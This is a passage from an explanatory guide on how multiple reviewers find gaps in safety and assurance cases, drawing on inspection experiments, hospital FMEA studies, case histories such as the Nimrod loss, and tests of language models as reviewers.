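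If the mixed team finds 82 per cent of the original gaps, discussion preserves 90 per cent of those findings, and 80 per cent of repairs succeed, the team removes about 59 per cent of the gaps (0.82 × 0.90 × 0.80). Asking the help-desk manager to test the repaired log might help more than adding a fifth reviewer, because she knows what she was trying to find out, while the engineers may know only which field she objected to.

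Repairs also take time and money, which reviewers usually don't control. A larger team that first sees the case after development is finished may find more gaps but still change very little. Hawkins points out that authors who write a case that late are under more pressure to show that the system is safe.

### Estimating what everybody missed

Reviewers who work separately can use the overlap between their lists of gaps to estimate how many gaps remain. The method is called capture-recapture. Ecologists use it to count animals such as the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and see what proportion has marks. If half the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish.

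Suppose one reviewer finds 12 gaps in the booking case and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found 6 of the first one's 12, which suggests that she finds about half of all gaps. If her 10 are half, there are 20 in total:

estimated total = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20.

Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different gaps, so the estimate is that 4 remain unseen.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. The reviewers will use different words, so somebody has to decide whether "staff can see too much" and "the log reveals identities" describe the same gap. An overlap of 5 instead of 6 would raise the estimate to 24 gaps, with 7 unseen, and an overlap of 7 would lower it to about 17, with 2 unseen.

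A more serious problem is that the method assumes the second reviewer is as likely to find a gap the first one found as a gap the first one missed. This assumption fails when the two have the same training. Suppose two of the engineers from the earlier example review a case with 40 gaps, 20 technical and 20 about the clinic. Each finds about 12 gaps, nearly all of them technical, with about 6 in common. The formula gives a total of 24. Since they have found 18 different gaps, they conclude that about 6 remain, when the true number is 22. Their findings overlap so much because they look in the same places, but in the formula, more overlap always means fewer gaps left to find.

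Reviewers with opposite strengths cause the reverse error, an overestimate. An engineer and a clinic worker would each find about 12 of the 40 gaps but have only about one in common, so the formula would estimate a total of well over 100. This pair finds the most gaps, but its estimate is useless. A director who wants to find many gaps and also estimate the total well could use two engineers and two clinic workers, and apply the formula to each pair for the kind of gap it is good at finding. This avoids most of the error if the gaps within each kind are about equally hard to find.

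No arrangement of the reviewers helps with a gap that none of them could find. Suppose the company that provides the language model keeps copies of the chats, and neither the supplier nor the clinic has any way to learn this. The gap is missing from every reviewer's list, so the estimate is the same whether there are no such gaps or fifty. The director can treat a high estimate from two similar reviewers as a reason to keep looking, but she can conclude from a low one only that they have probably found most of what people like them can find.

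## What experiments on multiple reviewers have found

An ideal experiment would give assurance cases with known gaps to single reviewers and to various kinds of teams, and count the gaps each found. Such experiments are very rare. Most of the measured evidence comes from related tasks, such as inspecting software documents, listing the ways a hospital procedure could go wrong, or looking for problems in a user interface. Even experiments on safety cases may address other questions, such as whether the notation of a safety case influences the structure of its argument, which Hobbs tested.

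The evidence is quite different for three claims that people often conflate: that more reviewers find more problems, that assigning them different angles adds a benefit beyond that of having more reviewers, and that discussion improves the result.

### Two reviewers and three real safety cases

The nearest thing to a direct test is *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), in which Greenwell, Knight and colleagues studied how common faulty reasoning is in real safety cases. They chose three published cases that readers without specialist knowledge could follow. The cases covered reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, storing radioactive waste in a layer of Swiss clay, and managing European airspace as a whole. Two members of the research team read the cases separately and highlighted any reasoning they considered fallacious. They then merged their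 lists and agreed on which items to keep.

| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| All three | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

Only 8 of the 45 fallacies (18 per cent) appeared on both reviewers' lists. Either reviewer alone would have missed about 40 per cent of the 45.

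However, 15 of the fallacies in the aircraft-separation case were instances of the same faulty inference. Reviewer B marked it every time, while reviewer A marked it a few times and then ignored it. If this inference counts only once, A found 24 fallacies and B found 12, with 5 in common and 31 in total. The overlap is still small, at 16 per cent, but the reviewers no longer look equally useful. B adds 7 fallacies to A's list, while A adds 19 to B's, and choosing A instead of B as the first reviewer doubles the number found in the first review. Greenwell and colleagues suggest that A found a greater variety because he had more training and experience in logic.

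Many of these fallacies, such as irrelevant premises and ambiguous wording, were not gaps. Five were omissions of key evidence, and the reviewers did not agree on any of those. They did agree on two faults in how the whole-airspace case combined its parts. The case did not consider what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region, so every region could follow its own rules while the airspace as a whole was unsafe. Dividing a case into parts can hide this kind of gap, but both reviewers saw it without being air-traffic specialists.

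Two reviewers are too few to establish how much reviewers in general agree. These two also belonged to a team that expected to find fallacies, and they had no independent list to check their findings against. But they worked separately on real assurance cases, which makes this study more relevant than much larger studies about software.

### Do more reviewers find more?

Adding a reviewer can't make the combined list of findings shorter. The more useful questions are how much longer the list gets, whether the additions are real, and whether one reviewer could have found them by working for longer. Greenwell and colleagues' study can't show whether more time would have been enough, because neither reviewer did a second review.

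In N-fold inspection, a software engineering method, several teams independently inspect the same requirements document and somebody combines their findings. Martin and Tsai ran a pilot study in 1990, described in *N-Fold Inspection*, and judged the method cost-effective. In a follow-up published in 1992, *An Experimental Study of Fault Detection in User Requirements Documents*, Schneider, Martin and Tsai gave nine independent teams a document containing a known number of planted faults. Individual teams had low detection rates, and combining their lists raised the detection rate. Because the researchers had planted the faults, they could also count how many each team missed, which is impossible with an ordinary document.

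Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer modelled the same effect in 1993 for people who look for usability problems in software. Their model is the detection formula from the previous section, with every problem equally likely to be found. In the projects they studied, an evaluator's chance of finding a given problem averaged about 0.31, so five evaluators would find 84 per cent of the problems. This figure is too high if some problems are harder to find than others.

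Morten Hertzum and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen later reviewed studies of how much usability evaluators agree. Of the problems found by at least one of two evaluators, the average share found by both ranged from 5 to 65 per cent across the studies. The 18 per cent for the safety cases is towards the lower end of this range.

In 2009, two teams of hospital staff in England did something closer to building a safety case. Each carried out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. In an FMEA, a team maps a process step by step, lists how each step could fail, and scores each failure for severity, likelihood and how easily somebody would notice it. The two teams produced similar maps, with five main steps. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 of the 83 different failures (20 per cent) were on both lists. Two competent teams can therefore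 list very different hazards even when they map the process in nearly the same way. Some of the difference may be real, though, because the teams came from different hospitals, whose routines may have differed.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, then compared the teams' lists with 22 incidents that hospital staff had reported over three years. Thirteen were of types the teams had thought of. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses, the failure staff reported most often, and two were prescriptions for giving the drug by the wrong route. A consultant who saw the analysis afterwards noticed that it also left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age.

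Shebl and colleagues wanted varied teams and invited 70 people, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists and laboratory staff, but only 14 took part. Neither team listed omitted doses, perhaps because a map of how staff give a drug makes it easy to forget that they might not give it at all. Applying the HAZOP guide word "no" to "give the dose" would have led the teams directly to that possibility, so in this case a better prompt might have helped more than a third team.

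The incident reports also allow a rough check on capture-recapture. An overlap of 17 gives an estimate of 147 possible failures in total (50 × 50 / 17), which would mean the teams had found 56 per cent. Their lists covered 59 per cent of the reported incidents, which is very close, though with 22 incidents this could easily be luck. The hospitals could not have learned from the total, even if it was accurate, that the missing failures included the one staff reported most.

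Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021), in *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, report much more overlap between two teams of pharmacists at a hospital in Sri Lanka. Their headline figure of 69 shared failures can't be right, because one team listed only 42. In their detailed table, Team B also found 24 of the 34 failures attributed to Team A. But the pharmacists worked in the same department and had attended the same safety workshop, and one researcher facilitated every meeting of both teams and could have carried ideas between them. The high overlap is therefore weak evidence that the lists were nearly complete.

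Experiments on code inspection in industry give less support for adding reviewers. Differences between reviewers, authors and pieces of code explained far more of the variation in defects found than the structure of the inspection did, including the size and number of teams. NASA's inspection records do show that inspections with the recommended number of participants found more defects, but team sizes were not randomly assigned, and projects that follow one recommendation may be more careful in other ways.

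There is strong evidence from several fields, including safety cases, that a second independent reviewer usually finds something new. The evidence about how much she adds is much weaker, and the amount depends on who she is, who reviewed before her and how the findings are counted. The clinic's director can't determine from these results how many reviewers would be enough for the booking case.

### Do assigned angles add anything?

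Telling each reviewer what to look for might get more out of the same number of people. *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, a 1995 experiment, tested this idea on 48 graduate students in teams of three. Some students read a document unaided or with a checklist and looked for faults of every kind. Others followed scenarios, each giving a systematic way to find one class of fault.

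In perspective-based reading, a method from Basili, Green and colleagues, one person reads a requirements document as a tester, another as a developer and another as a user. The person reading as a tester might try to write tests from the document and notice where it doesn't give enough detail. Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues tried the idea on software design documents in *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection*.

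| Readers | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 48 graduate students | Scenarios against checklists or unaided reading | Readers with scenarios found more faults. |
| Professional developers at NASA | Perspectives against the developers' usual method | Perspectives did better where there was a significant difference, but helped less on NASA's own documents than on general ones. |
| 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom | Perspectives against checklists, for code | Teams with perspectives found more different defects, at a lower cost per defect. |
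| 18 practitioners | Perspectives against checklists, for design documents | Teams of three with perspectives were 41 per cent more effective. |
| 30 graduate students | User, tester and designer perspectives against one another | The perspectives did not differ significantly in how many defects they found or in which ones. |

Most of these results favour assigning reviewers different angles, but the reason is unclear. Unlike a reader with a checklist, a reader with a perspective looks for different things from her colleagues and has a task that makes her work through the document actively. Either difference could explain why her team finds more. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare a team whose members all use the same perspective with a team whose members use different ones.

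The experiment with 30 students comes closest to doing this. If students reading as testers find much the same defects as those reading as users, a team with both should do no better than a team with two testers. This suggests that active reading may account for much of the benefit in the other experiments. It doesn't rule out a benefit from variety, because a student told to think like a tester still has only a student's knowledge. *The empirical investigation of perspective based reading data analysis* (2015), a blog post about the NASA experiment's data, also cautions that professional developers know student performance tends to be unrealistic.

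Instructions can direct a reviewer's attention, but they can't supply experience. If the supplier asked one of its engineers to review the booking case as a help-desk manager, he might think to ask what support staff can read, but he probably still wouldn't think of the booking times. The experiments mostly test the effect of instructions, while the argument for mixed teams in the previous section depends on what reviewers know. There are few direct measurements of the effect of reviewers' knowledge, and the consultant who thought of allergies is only one example.

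There is therefore fairly good evidence for giving each reviewer of a software document a specific task, but it is still unclear whether variety itself helps. Specific tasks should also help with assurance cases, which are easy to read passively. A reviewer who has to write a counter-case, or trace every place where the assistant stores a name, must reconstruct parts of the argument for herself. Assigning these tasks takes little effort, so the director can reasonably do it before anyone has tested it on assurance cases.

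### What discussion adds and loses

Many software teams used to treat the inspection meeting as the place to find defects. Watts Humphrey, an expert on software processes, said that teams first find about 25 per cent of defects at the meeting. Lawrence Votta found a share of about 5 per cent in a case study of 50 design inspections in industry.

Differences in preparation may explain some of this disagreement. In a later study of code inspections, high gains at meetings were associated with particular developers. Some developers searched for faults alone and used the meeting to collect them. Others used their time alone mainly to get to know the code, and searched for faults at the meeting. A team of developers who prepare the second way will find many faults at its meeting, but this doesn't show that talking helped, because the members might have found the same faults alone.

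These percentages also don't account for real gaps that reviewers wrongly dismiss in a meeting. Suppose the reviewers of the booking case bring 38 real gaps to a meeting and notice 2 more while they talk, so the meeting finds 5 per cent of the 40 gaps. If they also dismiss 3 real gaps, they leave with 37, one fewer than if they had just combined their lists. In the experiment with 48 students, meetings produced no net improvement because the losses offset the gains.

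Grünbacher, Halling and Biffl, who developed software to support inspection meetings, attribute such losses partly to poor meeting techniques. They say the purpose of a meeting is to agree on a list of defects, remove false alarms and spread knowledge among the team. Only the first two affect the list, and a team can do both well without finding new defects.

*An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings* describes a controlled experiment that a research team began because two of its own industrial case studies contradicted each other. The experiment compares two methods that include a meeting with one that does not, and measures how many faults individuals find, how many teams find, and how many are first found after individual reading. A comparison like this is much more informative than the share of defects found at meetings, because that share doesn't show what the same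 people would have found if they had spent the time differently.

In hazard analysis, discussion seems to change how people rate the listed failures more than which failures are listed. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* describes how staff at a British centre assessed lung radiotherapy. A facilitator drew up 34 possible failures, and staff individually scored them for severity, likelihood and ease of detection. For half of the failures, scores on at least one scale differed by more than 5 points out of 10. The staff then met, agreed on final scores, removed two failures and added four. The four additions are a benefit, but discussion may not have produced all of them, because the staff had been asked only to score the facilitator's list and some may have thought of a missing failure before the meeting.

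People can also disagree because they understand the same words differently. *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* describes a similar exercise with physicists from several institutions and attributes the initial spread of scores to different readings of how the failures were defined. At a consensus meeting, the participants rewrote the failures as concrete examples, and the scores moved closer together. Discussion is useful for resolving such differences, but closer scores are not evidence that the list of failures is complete.

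An experiment on judging safety gives a reason to be careful about consensus. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) asked 12 experts from several European countries to judge how likely a safety function was to fail when needed. The function came from a case study in a nuclear research project. The experts gave judgements after a short presentation, after receiving answers to their own questions, after seeing the answers to everyone else's, and after a discussion. Most were fairly optimistic, and together they had about 90 per cent confidence that the function would fail less than once in 100 demands. Three gave it a very high failure rate. The true rate was unknown, so the experiment could not show who was right, and averaging the 12 judgements would have hidden the disagreement.

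There is only weak evidence that meetings find many new defects, at least when people have searched carefully beforehand. There is stronger evidence that meetings remove some false alarms and lose some true findings, but it does not establish which effect is usually larger. Reviewers of an assurance case can guard against losing true findings by writing down what they found before they meet and recording a reason for each finding they drop.

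### False alarms and the missing answer key

When a researcher plants a fault in a requirements document, everybody can agree afterwards on whether a reader found it. It is seldom this clear whether a reviewer has found a real fault in an assurance case. The reviewer may report that an argument needs another sub-claim, and the author may reply that the existing ones already cover the point, even when both are competent and sincere.

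A study of doubts about real assurance cases shows how hard it is to agree. In earlier research, two safety experts had rated 171 defeaters that a language model had written for two cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and the other for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. The experts gave each defeater 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it stated what was wrong, where the problem was and why it mattered. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, calculated how far the ratings agreed. They used Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

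kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The experts' kappas ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. The lowest was for their ratings of why the cruise-control doubts mattered. They gave the same rating to 42 of 75 defeaters (56 per cent), but chance alone would have produced about 57 per cent agreement because both experts gave most of the defeaters full marks.

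A low kappa can therefore exaggerate disagreement when most ratings are the same. The experts were also judging doubts they were given rather than searching a case for gaps. Still, they often disagreed about whether a written doubt was specific and reasonable, and two reviewers who find different doubts must also judge this before they can agree on a joint list. Rohlinger and colleagues propose software that rates the doubts automatically. This could make ratings more consistent, but they could still be wrong, especially if the software learned from the same two experts.

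More reviewers may find more gaps, but without an answer key somebody has to check which ones are real. Suppose two reviewers of the booking case each report 8 real gaps and 4 false alarms. Four of the real gaps are on both lists, but the false alarms are all different because each reviewer has misunderstood different things. The joint list contains 12 real gaps and 8 false alarms, so the share of false alarms rises from 33 to 40 per cent. If a third reviewer adds 3 new real gaps and another 4 false alarms, it rises to 44 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is likely wherever reviewers share more of their true findings than of their mistakes. The team then finds more real gaps with each reviewer, but each additional one takes more time to check.

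It would be a mistake to avoid this by choosing only reviewers who raise few false alarms, because an objection that looks like a false alarm can reveal a gap in the case. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on reviewing assurance cases automatically, points out that case authors may assume reviewers know as much about the system as its developers. An outside reviewer might object that the booking case ignores backups, and an engineer might reply that the assistant doesn't have any. Although the reviewer was wrong about the system, the case should have stated that there are no backups if the argument depends on it.

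Other false alarms are worthless. They may rest on a misreading or be too vague to investigate. Language models reviewing cases add to this problem because they sometimes invent faults or make comments too generic to be useful, as *LLMs as Judges* also found.

Discussion is more valuable for assurance cases than the software experiments suggest, because reviewers have to judge each reported gap. Software inspectors can often settle a dispute by checking the requirement or running the program, but reviewers of an argument may have only each other's reasons to go on. A meeting can therefore be worth holding even if it adds no findings. Discussion is also riskier for assurance cases, because a confident author can talk a hesitant reviewer out of a true finding, and no test will later show that the reviewer was right.

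Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials in which students and professional engineers would look for fallacies in safety arguments, to test whether their taxonomy of fallacies helped. Similar trials could provide better evidence on multiple reviewers by comparing one reviewer with several, engineers with mixed teams, and lists made separately with lists revised in a meeting. Researchers could delete sub-claims from a good case to create known gaps, and leave other arguments intact to measure false alarms.

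In experiments that compare reviewers, each reviewer must read the whole case before seeing anyone else's findings. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review in which two reviewers instead took separate branches and then criticised each other's work. This saves time but doesn't produce two independent lists of findings to compare.

Planted gaps are limited to those the researchers thought of. The incident reports in the hospital study suggest a way around this. Researchers could take the original safety cases of systems that later failed, give them to reviewers who don't know what happened, and check who finds the gap that the failure revealed.

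## Building and reviewing a case together

People can contribute to an assurance case by writing it together, challenging it from inside the organisation, or assessing it from outside. Each approach reveals different gaps and has different drawbacks.

| Arrangement | Gaps it is good at finding | Gaps it tends to leave | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint building | Places where one part of the system depends on another | Assumptions that all the authors share | The authors' time, including time spent agreeing on words |
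| Internal challenge | Differences between what the case describes and what staff do | Habits that everybody in the organisation regards as normal | Staff time, and friction between colleagues |
| Independent assessment | Unstated assumptions, and evidence that convinces only insiders | Facts that nobody wrote down | Fees, access to confidential material, and changes late in the project |

### Joint building: the Large Hadron Collider

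The Large Hadron Collider at CERN sends beams of particles around a 27-kilometre ring. A stray beam can damage the machine, so a protection system has to detect trouble and extract the beam within a fraction of a millisecond. In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues describe how three engineers from a Canadian firm and a doctoral student wrote an assurance case for this system from public documents. The work took 91.9 workdays over about three months. The case had 506 elements, including 105 defeaters.

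Each author took one of the four main subsystems. They met twice a week for about two hours to review the argument and look for connections between its branches. If all four attended every meeting during the seven weeks of writing, the meetings took about 14 workdays, or 15 per cent of the total.

They found six places where one branch depended on another. For example, one author argued that a set of absorbers could safely take in a stray beam, which is true only if the particles in the beam have their normal density. The absorbers can't control that, so the author recorded the doubt as a defeater. The answer was in a colleague's branch, which covered the system that monitors the beam. All six connections came up under defeaters. Writing down a doubt that your own subsystem can't answer gives your colleagues something specific to help with.

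Joint writing also led to inconsistent terms, which a single author would probably have avoided. The early drafts used "signal", "communicate" and "provide" for the same transfer of information, and reviewers couldn't tell whether the differences were deliberate. The team had to agree on a set of terms and rewrite the case.

Five more engineers then reviewed the case, followed by three senior experts from CERN. Viger and colleagues calculate that the team had identified 102 of 108 relevant defeaters, or 94 per cent. This figure is weaker evidence of completeness than it seems, because the 108 include only doubts that the authors or the CERN experts thought of, and the experts started from the authors' list instead of writing their own. Of the six "missed" defeaters, two were already on the list but marked as irrelevant, three were existing claims that the experts turned into defeaters, and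 only one was new. The experts may have added so little because there was little left to find, or because people who are checking a list of 105 doubts seldom think of new ones.

The study did not compare the team with an author working alone. One person writing all four branches might also have noticed the six connections, but would first have had to learn all four subsystems.

### Internal challenge: BlackBerry QNX

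BlackBerry QNX makes an operating system for safety-critical products such as cars. Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, reports that the company prepared six assurance cases for this system between 2010 and 2016. Each contained two versions of the argument, one in GSN for outside auditors and one as a network of probabilities for the company's own safety engineers. All six satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 case, the company switched to eliminative argumentation and found more than twenty problems that it had missed before.

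Some of the problems concerned procedures and others were technical. Hobbs describes three:

- Programmers had to publish the results of an automatic check with every code change. They did so the first time, but not always when a reviewer sent the code back and they submitted it again.
- The document that tells customers about safety-related bugs sometimes went out late.
- Engineers tested the core of the operating system by deliberately introducing errors, but these did not fully represent the random errors that occur in real use.

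The earlier cases had covered the code checks, but what they claimed about the checks was partly false, so at least the first of these problems was not a missing sub-claim. Some problems were trivial, but others took time to fix, and the company had to send the certification body thirteen requests explaining how it would deal with them.

Some programmers had known about the code checks for a while. When the safety engineers asked whether people followed the process, the programmers said yes. They mentioned the resubmitted code only when asked for an occasion when somebody hadn't followed it. It had worried them but had never seemed serious enough to report. Writing the argument in two notations hadn't helped, because both versions started from the same favourable question.

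This is the company's own account, and it doesn't separate the effect of the new method from that of other changes between 2016 and 2018. But Hobbs explains the mechanism well, and it is easy to copy. The booking assistant's supplier could ask its support staff "When did you last see a patient's name that you didn't need?" instead of "Do you follow the privacy policy?"

### Checking one another: the Aspen service

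Where there is no regulator, parties with conflicting interests can check one another's claims. *Continuously revised assurance cases with stakeholders’ cross-validation* (Kuramitsu, 2016) describes a trial of this on Aspen, a website that gave students programming exercises. The trial was part of DEOS, a Japanese research project on dependable systems. A programmer from one firm developed Aspen, an engineer from another firm operated it, an instructor used it in her class, and Kuramitsu owned it. Any of them could attach a signed objection to another's claim. If nobody objected to a claim and it later led to a failure, all of them shared responsibility for the failure.

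The operator raised nine objections to the developer's claims before the service opened. One was that a disk failure could destroy stored data. It was too late to change the storage, so the operator agreed to handle disk failures while running the service. The participants revised the developer's claims ten times but the operator's only twice, because the instructor and the owner didn't know enough about servers to question the operator's claims.

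Then the service failed in the middle of a class because the servers couldn't cope with 40 students at once. The operator had claimed that the servers could scale out, meaning that they could add capacity as demand grew. The operator had never tested this claim, and nobody had objected to it.

The participants later found a second fault, in the context of the top-level claim. The context assumed that 100 students would submit their work from home, with at most five connected at once. Noticing the fault required no knowledge of servers. The instructor probably knew that her whole class would log in together, but somebody would have had to ask her what happened in a lesson and compare her answer with the number in the case.

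Kuramitsu concludes that the participants' expertise limits this kind of checking. Shared responsibility gave everyone a reason to look for faults, but the instructor still didn't know enough about servers. The written argument was useful after the failure, when the operator first suspected software bugs and the participants used the case to trace the problem back to the untested claim. All four people had accepted that claim without testing it, though one small project is too little evidence to judge how often cross-checking works.

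### Independent assessment

Independent assessors usually know less about a system than its builders do, but they don't share the builders' reasons for trusting it. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016), which the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) in Britain hosts, requires independent safety assessors (ISAs) to show that they understand the technology, the setting and the kind of argument in the case, and to bring in specialists for anything they don't understand. An auditor of the booking assistant might need help from somebody who has worked in a clinic.

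The assessor then decides how many strands of the argument to examine (coverage) and how far to follow each one down towards the evidence (depth). The ISA Working Group wants assessors to consider how likely the case is to contain significant mistakes and how much harm the system could do at worst. Inexperienced authors may make mistakes because the work is unfamiliar, and experienced ones may be complacent. Basing the decision on the risk that the case itself reports would be a mistake, because a serious error could lead the case to conclude that the risk is tiny, and a light assessment would probably miss that error. For a demanding assessment, the working group suggests several readers, calculations repeated by a different method, and a structured analysis of whether the list of hazards is complete.

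The working group recommends informal warnings as soon as a concern appears, because late findings leave little time for changes. It also lets assessors look at drafts, although their verdict applies only to the final version. The client may comment on the assessor's report but can't veto it. But an assessor who has commented on drafts for a year may come to regard the case as partly her own, so a colleague who has not seen the drafts could read the final version.

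### A procedure for several reviewers

A good starting point is the four-step review that Tim Kelly published in 2007 and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group later included in its standard. *LLMs as Judges* describes the steps:

1. Argument comprehension: find the claims, the evidence and the links between them.
2. Well-formedness: look for structural faults, such as circular arguments and claims with no support.
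3. Expressive sufficiency: check that the wording and the accompanying documents are clear and complete enough to understand.
4. Criticism and defeat: judge whether the premises are enough to support the conclusion, and look for defeaters.

Each step depends on the ones before it, and the last is the hardest. Kelly warned that reviewers who have to extract the argument from a long document may comment only on its presentation.

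Kelly's steps describe what one reviewer should do. A group also has to decide when to work separately and when to talk. The following sequence fits his steps and the IET guidance into a review by several people. Its parts have some support from practice and experiments, but nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence.

1. **Agree on the scope.** The director, the authors and the reviewers write down the decision, the system version, the period and the meaning of the main terms. They also settle the coverage and depth of the review.
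2. **Read alone.** Every reviewer works through the whole case, using Kelly's first three steps, and writes down every doubt before seeing anyone else's.
3. **Pool the doubts.** A coordinator combines the lists and keeps each reviewer's name and original wording.
4. **Assign angles.** Each reviewer takes a specific task for Kelly's fourth step.
5. **Swap parts.** Reviewers criticise one another's work, as two reviewers of Google DeepMind's case did in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.
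6. **Resolve or accept each doubt.** A named person refutes it, repairs the gap, or asks the director to accept the risk.
7. **Reread the first lists.** Every reviewer checks her original doubts against the final version of the case.

The angles should differ in what the reviewer has to do and, where possible, in what she already knows.

| Angle | Task | Who could take it for the booking assistant |
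|---|---|---|
| Property and scope | Describe several events that would count as a disclosure, and check that the top-level claim rules out each one. | The clinic's director |
| System model | Compare the diagram with the running system, its access settings and its bills. | An engineer from another team |
| Hazards | Apply guide words such as "no" and "other than" to every action in the diagram. | A security tester |
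| Logic | Look for a situation in which all the sub-claims are true and the claim above them is false. | An outside assessor |
| Evidence | Repeat some of the tests, and trace the results to the right version and settings. | A tester who did not run the originals |
| Operations | Describe a bad day, with the calendar down and a temporary receptionist at the desk. | The help-desk manager |
| Affected users | Describe who else might see what the assistant sends to a patient. | A patients' representative |

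Fewer than seven people can cover the seven angles. A small supplier might assign one reviewer the system model and the evidence, and another the hazards and the logic. It should be more hesitant to give operations or affected users to an engineer with no experience of the clinic.

Doubts from earlier cases belong in the third step, after everyone has made their own list. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, the defeaters for the coding agent's case came from an inherited list, a group brainstorm and the drafting. Many of the inherited ones would have defeated an argument that relied only on the model's lack of ability, but were less serious for a case that also relied on controls. Reviewers therefore have to judge old doubts against the new argument.

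Suppose the booking assistant now e-mails each patient a summary of the appointment. The patients' representative writes on her first list, "My husband reads my e-mail." An engineer writes, "The e-mail could go to the wrong address." The coordinator merges the two doubts under "e-mail", and the supplier responds to both by asking patients to confirm their addresses. When the representative rereads her own list, she sees that her doubt is still open, because her husband can still learn from a correctly addressed e-mail why she is seeing a doctor. The supplier can then remove the reason for the visit from the summary.

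If the supplier had dismissed her doubt, the reason would matter as much as the decision. Gohar and colleagues recommend recording the rationale and assumptions behind every dismissal, so that later reviewers can check them. Instead of just writing "out of scope", the supplier would need to state an assumption that the director could disagree with, such as "The clinic accepts that people who share an e-mail account can read each other's messages".

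### How groups miss what is in front of them

The Nimrod safety case passed through several organisations, and none of them closed its gaps. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod suffered a catastrophic mid-air fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had written the safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, had acted as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave held BAE Systems substantially responsible for the failure of the case and QinetiQ partly responsible, according to his 2009 findings quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

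According to the findings reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Some hazards were both, including the risk of a catastrophic fire at a hot-air duct. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that the work was finished and ready to sign off.

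Finding the booking times had taken a help-desk manager's experience, but anyone with the full hazard list could have found the Nimrod gap by counting the open entries. More reviewers would not have helped if they had all relied on the same presentation. A long effort does not guarantee a good case either. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* reports that the Nimrod case took four years to produce, and that Haddon-Cave considered it "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

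One cause was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, as Haddon-Cave says in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. This assumption made the safety case a paperwork exercise. It resembles groupthink, in which members of a group value agreement so much that they stop testing the group's view. But people in separate organisations can hold the same mistaken belief without any pressure to agree, and this needs a different remedy. Writing doubts down in private helps with groupthink because it protects people who disagree but don't want to say so. If everyone believes that the aircraft is safe, their private lists may all be short, and somebody needs to write a counter-case.

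Responsibility can also become unclear, because each organisation may assume that the others are doing the real checking. The handover meetings made this easy, whether or not it happened. A signature that means only "reviewed" can lead to the same mistake. The booking case's assessor could instead sign a statement that she read all the sub-claims, repeated 50 of the test chats and did not examine the memory tests. The director would then know that somebody still has to check the memory.

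A reviewer who defers reads the claim but accepts it because its author is the expert, as Aspen's instructor and owner did with the operator's claims. From outside, this looks much the same as not reading the claim. A non-expert can still ask what test the claim rests on and what would happen if it were false. Asking the operator "Have you tried it with 40 people?" would have been enough.

Inconsistent terms can hide a disagreement, since engineers and receptionists who mean different things by "record" can approve the same claim. A glossary helps, but asking each reviewer for an example of a disclosure may reveal the difference sooner.

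After the *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the British government agreed to change its approach to safety cases and accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations. Haddon-Cave welcomed both decisions in a statement.

### Language models as extra reviewers

A language model can read a case in minutes, and suppliers can run it as often as they like. *LLMs as Judges* tested four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on four published assurance cases, using Kelly's four steps as the review criteria. The models produced 960 reviews, using three styles of instruction and five runs of each combination. One of the researchers rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 for how informative, coherent and useful it was.

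Detailed instructions made a large difference. DeepSeek-R1 had the best average, 1.95, when its instructions included step-by-step guidance and a sample review. GPT-4o had the worst, 3.59, when its instructions included neither. The models did best at finding structural faults, but they still missed some unsupported claims and duplicate labels. Average usefulness ratings for criticising the argument, the step most relevant to completeness, ranged from 2.7 to 4.55.

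The models also raised false alarms. In the case for an infusion pump, two different claims had the same label, and Gemini reported both as unsupported when one had support. Models often flagged documents that the case mentioned but the researchers had not supplied. People who know the system would find such objections useless.

These results don't show how many real gaps the models found, because there was no agreed list of gaps to check against. The models tested were also from 2024 and 2025. Newer models are much more capable and may make fewer of these mistakes, but only a test on cases with known gaps could show how many gaps they find.

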